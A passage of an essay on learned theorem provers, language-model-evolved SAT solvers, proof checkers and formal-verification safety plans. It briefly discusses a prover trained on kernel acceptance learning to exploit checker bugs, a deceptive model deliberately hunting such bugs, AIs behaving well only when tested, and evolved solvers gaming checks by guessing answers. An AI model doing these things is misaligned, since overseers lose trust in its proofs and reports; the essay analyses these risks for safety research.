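Mining loses much of what the model can do, and about half of the steps in Claude's written proofs never became lemmas in Strat2Rocq. In one proof, Claude correctly replaced n + q·n with (1 + q)·n, but did not list this as a lemma when asked to summarise its steps. In other cases, the repair process couldn't find a Rocq proof of a lemma. Claude also made mistakes. One theorem required deriving a contradiction from the faulty rule "if P implies Q, then not-P implies not-Q", but Claude declared the rule valid and refused to write a proof.

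Mined lemmas and tactics are fixed before the prover starts on a new theorem, and better mining may not remove this limit. A model that runs during the search can generate a new lemma for that theorem alone. Routine theorems rarely need a new lemma, but the Unique Games proof depended on a code that nobody had written down before.

### SAT solvers that language models rewrote

SAT solvers suit this approach because tests can measure the effect of any change to their code within hours, and certificates reveal wrong answers. An early attempt, *AutoSAT*, used language models to rewrite a solver's heuristics. It beat the old solver MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of problems but beat the much stronger Kissat on only four.

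Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, let language models edit an entire solver. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers from the 2024 SAT competition. In each cycle, one Claude model planned a change and another wrote the code. The new solver then ran on the 400 problems of the 2024 competition, which took about an hour on 800 machines. The results guided the next change. After 70 cycles, the researchers compared three of the evolved solvers with the two best from 2025, on the 2025 problems:

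| Solver | Solved, of 400 |
|---|---|
| Three SATLUTION solvers | 347, 345 and 344 |
| AE-Kissat-MAB, 2025 winner | 334 |
| Kissat, 2025 runner-up | 331 |

The best evolved solver solved 3.9% more problems than the official winner. SATLUTION did not take part in the competition. The researchers ran these tests on their own machines, where the two official solvers also did slightly better than in the competition. If the researchers picked the three evolved solvers by their 2025 results, that would also raise those solvers' scores a little. But SATLUTION evolved them using only 2024 problems, so the lead can't come from tuning on the test set.

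Every new version had to pass two stages before its speed counted. It first had to compile and answer 115 easy formulas correctly. It then ran on a larger set of formulas with known answers. If it reported a solution, a program checked it against the formula, and if it reported that none existed, an external checker had to accept its certificate. Four versions failed on answers or certificates, and 11 crashed on some problems. No version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition problems.

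The models also needed written rules about what they could change. In an early trial of 20 cycles without such rules, seven versions failed and eight became much slower. Some changes saved time by making the solver guess that a formula had a solution instead of finding one. The certificate and solution checks caught this shortcut.

Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 competition winners as human-designed, but language models had rewritten part of AE-Kissat-MAB, which won the main track under official conditions. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution* that DeepSeek-R1 analysed strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 proposed new ones and Claude 3.7 wrote the code. The models mainly changed one heuristic, the function that decides which rule the solver uses after a restart.

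That victory came from formulas that have solutions, of which AE-Kissat-MAB solved 173 and Kissat 163, according to the official results from Codel and colleagues. Of the formulas without solutions, AE-Kissat-MAB solved 154, fewer than Kissat's 158 and the 161 solved by CaDiCaL, another solver by Armin Biere and colleagues. Results such as Schur number five depend on showing that no solution exists, so the winner's advantage was less useful for proving theorems of that kind.

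The choice of score can cause such an imbalance. When the feedback emphasised the number of problems solved, SATLUTION's early versions improved mostly on formulas without solutions. After the researchers added the competition's own score, which also rewards speed, the models shifted to improving performance on formulas with solutions.

### Three provers in the 2026 competition

The system descriptions in Sutcliffe's proceedings include three smaller cases. One is Prover9 2026-6A, Jeff Machado and Larry Lesyna's update of McCune's prover. Its learned part is a 147-node decision tree that orders its strategies. The developers built the tree by running every strategy on TPTP problems, and each of its 74 endpoints covers a broad class of problems. McCune's inference methods are unchanged, and his original automatic mode is one of the 96 strategies.

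In the developers' own tests, the new version of Prover9 solved about a third more problems than the 2009 version. The new version also uses several cores and filters axioms with SInE, so the tree accounts for only part of the gain. That gain would have raised Prover9's 2025 score in first-order logic from 119 to about 159, compared with Vampire's 455. A small readable selector can't make up for the difference between the underlying provers.

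Twee 2.7 has what Nick Smallbone describes as preliminary support for "discovering interesting term patterns during proof search". In group theory, for example, the expression i(x)·(y·x) often appears, and mathematicians call it a conjugate of y. A prover that gave it a short name, such as c(y, x), would count three symbols instead of six, and so would consider equations about conjugates earlier. This would be a step forward, though a much smaller one than inventing a property like the "strong" numbers in the proof about 2^65,536.

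The third case is VIP, a first-order prover from the University of Montpellier that its developers wrote quickly with extensive help from language models. It uses a conventional search, with a given-clause loop, SInE and a fixed portfolio of strategies, and doesn't call another prover. The developers don't expect it to match Vampire, E or Zipperposition. Language models can evidently help a small team build a working prover quickly, but VIP isn't evidence that they can replace decades of refinement.

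Models and people can both write code with unnoticed errors, and CASC treats their code alike. The organisers test provers on false conjectures before the competition. Afterwards they run every prover on the whole TPTP library, and they can disqualify one that turns out to be unsound.

### What a person can learn from the code

One mined tactic, "apply_constructor_auto_217", checks that the goal states a relation between two things, tries a fact about swapping neighbouring items in a list, and then calls two standard tactics. For most relations the fact about swapping can't apply, so the tactic adds nothing to the two standard calls. Anyone who knows Ltac can see this in a minute and remove or improve the tactic.

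Reading all 2,025 tactics from DeepSeek would take about 170 hours at five minutes each. Even then, a reader couldn't easily predict what they do together. Every lemma in the second Strat2Rocq test was true and readable, yet adding the whole set made CoqHammer worse on three of the four projects.

SATLUTION is even harder to understand. The evolved solvers add more than 10,000 lines to the originals, and Yu and colleagues say the changes are too entangled to measure the effect of each one. Every version includes a file with the model's stated reasons for the latest changes. These files help a reader follow the history, but a stated reason may be wrong even when the change works. Human-written solvers are also long and complicated, but their developers can at least explain what they intended.

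Some machine-written rules have no obvious reason behind them. A variant of AE-Kissat has three ways of rescaling its variables' scores, and it selects one using a pseudo-random number computed from the current size of the score increase. A person could work out every choice by hand without knowing why this should help. The rule is still transparent by the definition used for provers, as are the hundreds of machine-chosen settings in a Vampire schedule.

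Mined lemmas are easier to understand because each one is a mathematical statement. CoqHammer avoided an induction by using the lemma x¹ = x, and the finished proof shows where. A developer can also delete any lemma or tactic and rerun the same theorems to see what it contributed. Testing the deletion of each of 2,025 tactics on 6,199 theorems would take about 12.6 million proof attempts and would still miss the effects of removing several tactics at once.

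## What the record means for safety plans built on proof

Some researchers want powerful AI systems to come with a mathematical proof that they are safe. The rise of learned provers helps if this requires only a proof that a machine can check, because it doesn't matter whether Vampire or a language model found the proof. The record is more discouraging for plans that need the working AI system itself to be readable, because readable systems have fallen behind on the hardest mathematics.

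### What each plan needs

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) starts from the fact that a proof is much easier to check than to find. They propose that powerful AI should run only if its code and hardware are proven to meet requirements people have set. An AI can write the code and the proof, and a simple program checks the proof before anything runs. If the checker is sound, the AI can't prove a false theorem, however clever it is.

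*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of plans with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

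ARIA, a British government research agency, launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its director. In the original design, an AI proposes a way to run something like an electricity grid, and a "gatekeeper" lets it operate only with a certificate. If the grid stops behaving as the model predicts, a simpler backup controller takes over.

*Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that trains a small neural network on a task and automatically converts it into a Python program, which people can read and run instead of the network. Tegmark and Omohundro hope for this kind of conversion because proving things about a short program is much easier than proving them about billions of weights.

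| Plan | What people must be able to read | What the prover record means for it |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro's proof-carrying code | The requirements and the checker | Supports the hope that AI can find the proofs |
| Dalrymple and colleagues' guaranteed safe AI, and ARIA's programme | The world model, the specification and the checker | Supports the verifier and leaves the other two parts untouched |
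| Michaud and colleagues' programs from networks | The working system | Supports it for narrow tasks and weakens it for broad ones |

### Accepting a proof from an untrusted prover

A kernel checks each step of a proof regardless of who or what chose it, so an unreliable or deceptive prover that submits bad proofs wastes only computing time. Kleppmann (2025) used this argument in *Prediction* to forecast that AI would bring formal verification, the use of proofs to show that software meets a specification, into mainstream programming. Without a kernel, a bad step can go unnoticed even in a readable system, as the error in AlphaGeometry's published proof showed.

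The argument is weaker if the prover is looking for flaws in the kernel. An honest user would find a kernel bug only by accident. But developers often reward a learned prover whenever the kernel accepts a proof, so training could teach it to exploit any bug that makes acceptance easy, even if nobody intends this. A deceptive model could also search for bugs deliberately.

Kernels do have bugs. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau and colleagues, 2020) reports that people had found about one critical bug a year in Rocq. One affected a fast evaluator that the kernel used for large calculations. If a type had more than 256 basic cases, the evaluator could confuse two of them. A user could then define a function that returned "true" for one case and "false" for the other, and get the kernel to accept that true equals false, from which any statement can be proved. Hardly any ordinary proof uses such a type,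 but a program that tries millions of odd inputs might.

The usual defence is a second checker written by different programmers. Dalrymple and colleagues give the general formula for redundant parts. If each of two parts fails at most once in n cases and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. With n = 10,000, that is one case in 100 million. But two checkers for the same logic often share ideas and sometimes share mistakes, so their failures aren't fully independent. A prover that searches for a bug in both can also do much better than chance.

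Con-leche, one of the checkers of the Riemann proof, goes further with a proof of its own soundness. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem means that this proof has to assume something the checked logic can't prove. The proof also can't rule out a fault in the processor that runs the checker.

### Axioms, translations and formal statements

Even a perfect kernel checks only that a statement follows from its axioms. According to the Ethereum Foundation, people who rely on a set of Lean proofs about SP1, a virtual machine for programs built for the open processor design RISC-V, also have to trust the formal model of the processor, the tools that translated this model and SP1's own rules into Lean, the theorem statements, and any axioms or assumptions. Anyone who also runs a verified program in Lean has to trust Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

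In 2026, tests of a verified Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered, including a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime (kirancodes.me, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). The application code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, according to the passage that jmason.ie (2026) quotes.

Axioms are easier to control. A standard Lean proof uses at most three, and a tool can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Anthropic reports that Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only those three.

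A wrong specification is harder to spot. Symbolic Software (2026) describes one in a formally verified implementation of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. The formal specification, written by the company Cryspen, computed a different function from the official standard from its first version in August 2024. The project had also told its proof tool to assume that the code matched the specification instead of checking it, while a status page listed this part as verified. Completing the proof wouldn't have solved the problem, because it would have shown only that the code matched the wrong specification. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen, so this is one side's account.

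Older studies suggest that such failures outside the proofs are typical. Fonseca and colleagues' *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. The bugs came from wrong assumptions about things like the operating system, the network and the verification tools. This is good evidence that proofs work for the parts they cover, and that people should check what the proofs assume about the rest.

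### Comparator and ProoVer

A Lean file can also contain a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Its author might change the meaning of a symbol such as "<" a few hundred lines before the final statement, which would then look exactly like the target. Lean's tool comparator catches this as follows:

1. A person writes a short reference file with the intended statement and no proof.
2. Comparator compiles the submitted solution in a sandbox, so that the solution's code can't interfere with the check.
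3. It compares the two statements, including every definition they depend on.
4. It rejects any axiom that isn't on an approved list.
5. It runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

The person then has to read only the reference file and the library definitions it uses. Lean's lean-eval leaderboard accepts solutions only through comparator. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says comparator is becoming the standard way to validate a new Lean proof. Comparator confirmed that Claude had proved Fermat's Last Theorem as it is stated in Lean's main library. But if the reference file is wrong, comparator will check proofs against the wrong statement.

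First-order provers such as Vampire usually have no kernel, so a separate program has to check their proofs. The first competition for such programs, ProoVer, took place alongside CASC on July 27, 2026. According to the announcement *ProoVer-2026* (2026), each verifier received 50 valid proofs and 50 "evil" ones with deliberate errors. Verifiers had 30 seconds to mark each proof as verified, failed or uncertain.

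Here is an invented example of the kind of error a verifier has to catch. One axiom is that every number has a larger number, and another is that no number is larger than itself. A prover may give the larger number a name, but the name has to depend on the number it started with:

- **Correct:** for every x, f(x) is larger than x.
- **Wrong:** for every x, c is larger than x.

With the wrong version, the prover can set x to c and conclude that c is larger than itself. This contradicts the other axiom, so the prover can then "prove" any conjecture using only valid steps.

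ProoVer's *Proof Structure* also requires steps small enough for a standard prover to check. CASC introduced a related measure in 2026, when Sutcliffe began recording the largest number of earlier formulas that a proof combines in one step. If a step combines thirty formulas, confirming it may be nearly as hard as finding the proof. FORSYTE reports that the Vienna group that helps develop Vampire also built VaLeaDate, a proof checker that won an award for contributing the most valuable test problems.

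### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

Until recently, the amount of work needed to find proofs was a serious objection to safety plans of this kind. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel. This kind of kernel controls a computer's hardware and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years, according to He and colleagues, and required over 100,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of C code.

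Many of the theorems have the form {P} C {Q}, which means that if P holds before the program C runs, Q holds afterwards. In one, C swaps two access permissions, and both P and Q include the condition that no pointer leads to a missing object. The human proof has three steps. He et al. gave this theorem to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but both models failed after about a minute of reasoning and cited lemmas that don't exist. The researchers' own system reduced the experts' proof-writing effort by 71.1% on average.

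By October 2026, language models could handle far larger jobs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project began with fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to a library and watch for crashes. Claude turned the expected outcome of each test into a theorem about the compiled program. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact limits:

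- The theorems cover 239 test programs.
- On any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code).
- The program is a single self-contained file that runs one thread and has a fixed amount of memory.
- The result holds in a formal model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux.

A 64 MB input has about 512 million bits, so there are roughly 2^512,000,000 possible inputs, far too many to test. Rocq's kernel checked all the proofs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives a length that works out to about 750,000 lines per test program. Keles puts the total at a billion lines.

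The theorems don't show that the libraries are free of bugs. They don't cover functions that the tests never call or the versions of these libraries that run on ordinary Intel processors. A decompression library could return the wrong file without violating its theorem, unless the test included an assertion to catch that. Claude patched some of the libraries first, and their theorems apply only to the patched code. Claude also couldn't prove some targets, so the 239 are the successes from a larger set.

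The work took a few weeks. Even if all 15 people named on Anthropic's page had worked on it full-time for a month, the total would be only about 1.25 person-years, a small fraction of the effort for seL4. But seL4's proof shows that the code does what a detailed specification requires, which is much stronger than showing that it doesn't crash. Comparing the two projects therefore doesn't reliably measure how much the effort needed for a given proof has fallen, though it has clearly fallen a great deal.

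In November, Google DeepMind went beyond crashes and used a team of AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. One agent helped write the specifications, which people approved, and other agents then worked on the proofs without help.

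The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on specifications and a processor model, about 26,000 lines in total, that people have to trust. At a minute per line, one person could read those in about eleven working weeks, while reading the proofs would take more than fifty years. The theorems apply to a small test program for two-person conversations, not to the whole Signal library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

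Both projects worked with compiled programs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, adds that one processor model can be used for programs written in many languages. His team has published a proof of this kind for x86, the processor family in most PCs, which is harder to model than RISC-V. But people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux, and Keles points out that these need testing too.

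Now that proofs are this easy to produce, writing a good specification is the harder part of the job. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this argument in *The proof is in the spec*, which discusses a project in which a Claude model translated a software toolkit's code into Lean. The work led to 16 sets of bug fixes, but a proof about the Lean version applies to the real toolkit only if the two behave alike. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, but the point holds regardless. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* notes that even an accurate translation may be written in a form that makes later proofs needlessly hard.

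### A valid proof about an unsafe pump

A valid proof can fail to make a system safe. Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient a painkiller at the press of a button, at most once an hour. The specification is that no dose may exceed 4 mg. The program gives the requested dose or 4 mg, whichever is smaller. The proof takes one line, because the smaller of two numbers can't exceed either.

The specification omits whatever is left in the blood from earlier doses. Suppose that more than 10 mg in the blood is dangerous and that 80% of the drug remains after an hour. If the level just after one dose is x, it is 0.8x + 4 just after the next. A patient who presses the button every hour and gets the full dose reaches these levels:

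| Dose | Level in the blood |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 mg |
| 2 | 7.2 mg |
| 3 | 9.8 mg |
| 4 | 11.8 mg |

The fourth dose is dangerous, although the theorem is true and the program obeys it every time.

A better specification would limit the level in the blood to 10 mg, but this requires a world model. The fraction r that remains after an hour varies between patients, so suppose the developers assume only that it is never more than 0.9. The program keeps a cautious estimate u of the level, and gives the smallest of the requested dose, 4 mg and 10 − 0.9u. If the true level x is at most u after one dose, then after the next dose d it is

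r·x + d ≤ 0.9·u + d ≤ 10.

The middle expression is the new estimate. Both x and u start at zero, so the true level never exceeds 10 mg.

This caution means that if the patient keeps pressing the button, the dose soon falls to 1 mg an hour. In someone whose body removes half the drug every hour, the level then settles at 2 mg, which may not be enough to relieve the pain. The proof also depends on facts that no kernel can check. For example, a patient with kidney failure may retain more than 90% of the drug, or a nurse may inject the same painkiller by hand.

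### Harms that resist specification

Andrew Dickson's "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024) argues that proofs guarantee facts about symbols, and facts about the world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. The pump needed one number for each patient, but many of the harms people fear from AI are far more complicated. To prove that a DNA printer will never make a dangerous virus, for example, researchers would need to predict what any DNA sequence can do in a human body. Dickson also argues that people would have to measure the state of the world accurately and keep inspecting the hardware, since a proof about a machine's design doesn't cover a machine that someone has altered.

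Social harms are harder still to specify formally, because nobody has a mathematical definition of manipulating a voter. Keles makes a similar point about ordinary software: correctness has a clear mathematical definition for a database but not for a user interface.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is hard to define in general, but say it can sometimes be defined for a particular use. They also suggest using several specifications at once, in case one is wrong. Their world models don't have to be exact either. A model can allow for more outcomes than will occur, as with the limit of 0.9 for the pump, and a system can use a range of models if nobody knows which is right.

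Dalrymple and colleagues also compare their approach with testing, its main alternative. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. An AI could also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then. They hope theory will help here as it helped bridge engineers. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade.

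The comparison with bridges supports the use of theory, but engineers can measure the load on a bridge, and a bridge doesn't look for gaps in their model. Uncertainty about the model also limits how much a proof can promise:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

If a proof reduces the risk of failure within a world model to one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the overall risk can still only be bounded at about 1%. Better provers reduce the first risk but barely affect the second. An AI could also help build and test world models, but no proof-checking kernel could confirm that they were right.

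Tegmark and Omohundro avoid part of this problem by choosing narrower goals. For example, they propose hardware that stops working unless it keeps receiving cryptographically signed permission. Designers can specify this behavior without modeling voters or viruses, but it protects people only if somebody withholds permission at the right time.

### Proofs about neural networks

Another objection is that nobody can prove much about a large neural network. A typical verification problem gives a range for each input and asks whether the output can ever break some limit. Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and computes

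y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The quickest method bounds each ReLU separately. Each is at most 1, so y is at most 2, which isn't good enough. A better method bounds each ReLU by a straight line. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so y is at most 1, which completes the proof.

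If the lines are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases. Here it could treat positive and negative x separately, and one ReLU would disappear in each case. But a network with n undecided ReLUs can have up to 2^n cases. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in the VNN-COMP competition. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines line-based bounds with case splitting, won every year from 2021 to 2024. Its search follows written rules, so the leading method in this field has been a readable one. The 2022 problems included an image classifier with 138 million weights, but the DeepSeek model that *Pythagoras-Prover* uses for comparison has 671 billion, almost 5,000 times as many.

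The properties in the competition are also modest. Many concern whether a slight change to a single image can change the classifier's answer. Even a verifier that could handle the largest language models would need a formula specifying what the models must never write.

These proofs also have a translation problem. Most verifiers treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used this difference to construct small changes to images that made a network misclassify them, even though a verifier had certified that no such changes existed.

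However, a safety plan doesn't always need a proof about the network. The proof about the improved pump holds wherever the requested dose comes from, so even if an enormous neural network chose it, the level in the blood would stay below 10 mg under the same assumptions about the patient. ARIA's gatekeeper uses the same idea. It works well when a simple program can block every dangerous action, as it can for a pump. It is much harder to apply to a model that gives people advice, because a filter would have to recognise harmful advice in every form.

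### Replacing a network with a readable program

Michaud and colleagues' method avoids the problem of verifying a network by turning it into ordinary code. They train a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a list of numbers as its memory. Their program then looks for a way to describe this memory with a few whole numbers and searches for short formulas that update them. For example, a network that adds two binary numbers only needs to remember the carry. If the next digits are a and b and the carry is c, the rules are:

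- The output digit is 1 if an odd number of a, b and c are 1.
- The new carry is 1 if at least two of them are 1.

These two rules can replace the whole network, and a proof assistant can easily confirm that they add correctly. The method worked on 32 of 62 such tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed when it wrote programs directly. GPT-4 solved 30 in total. All of these tasks were small, so the results are weak evidence about networks that do more complicated work.

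The history of theorem provers offers some evidence about larger systems. HAGeo's heuristics and CoqHammer's mined tactics succeeded in narrow fields with quick, reliable tests. But nobody has turned the models behind the autumn 2026 proofs into readable rules that would let a conventional prover do the same. This weakens the hope that people could replace the most capable networks with readable programs with little loss.

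An extracted program might be useful even if nobody understood it. SATLUTION's tangled solvers, for example, produce certificates that are as easy to check as any others. For a safety proof, it may be enough that a prover can work with the code.

Opacity also matters less in mathematics than in most fields, because a kernel can check each finished proof. No kernel can check the answers of a model that advises a government or manages a company. People would gain most from a readable system in such work, but that work also requires the kind of broad knowledge that nobody has yet turned into readable rules.
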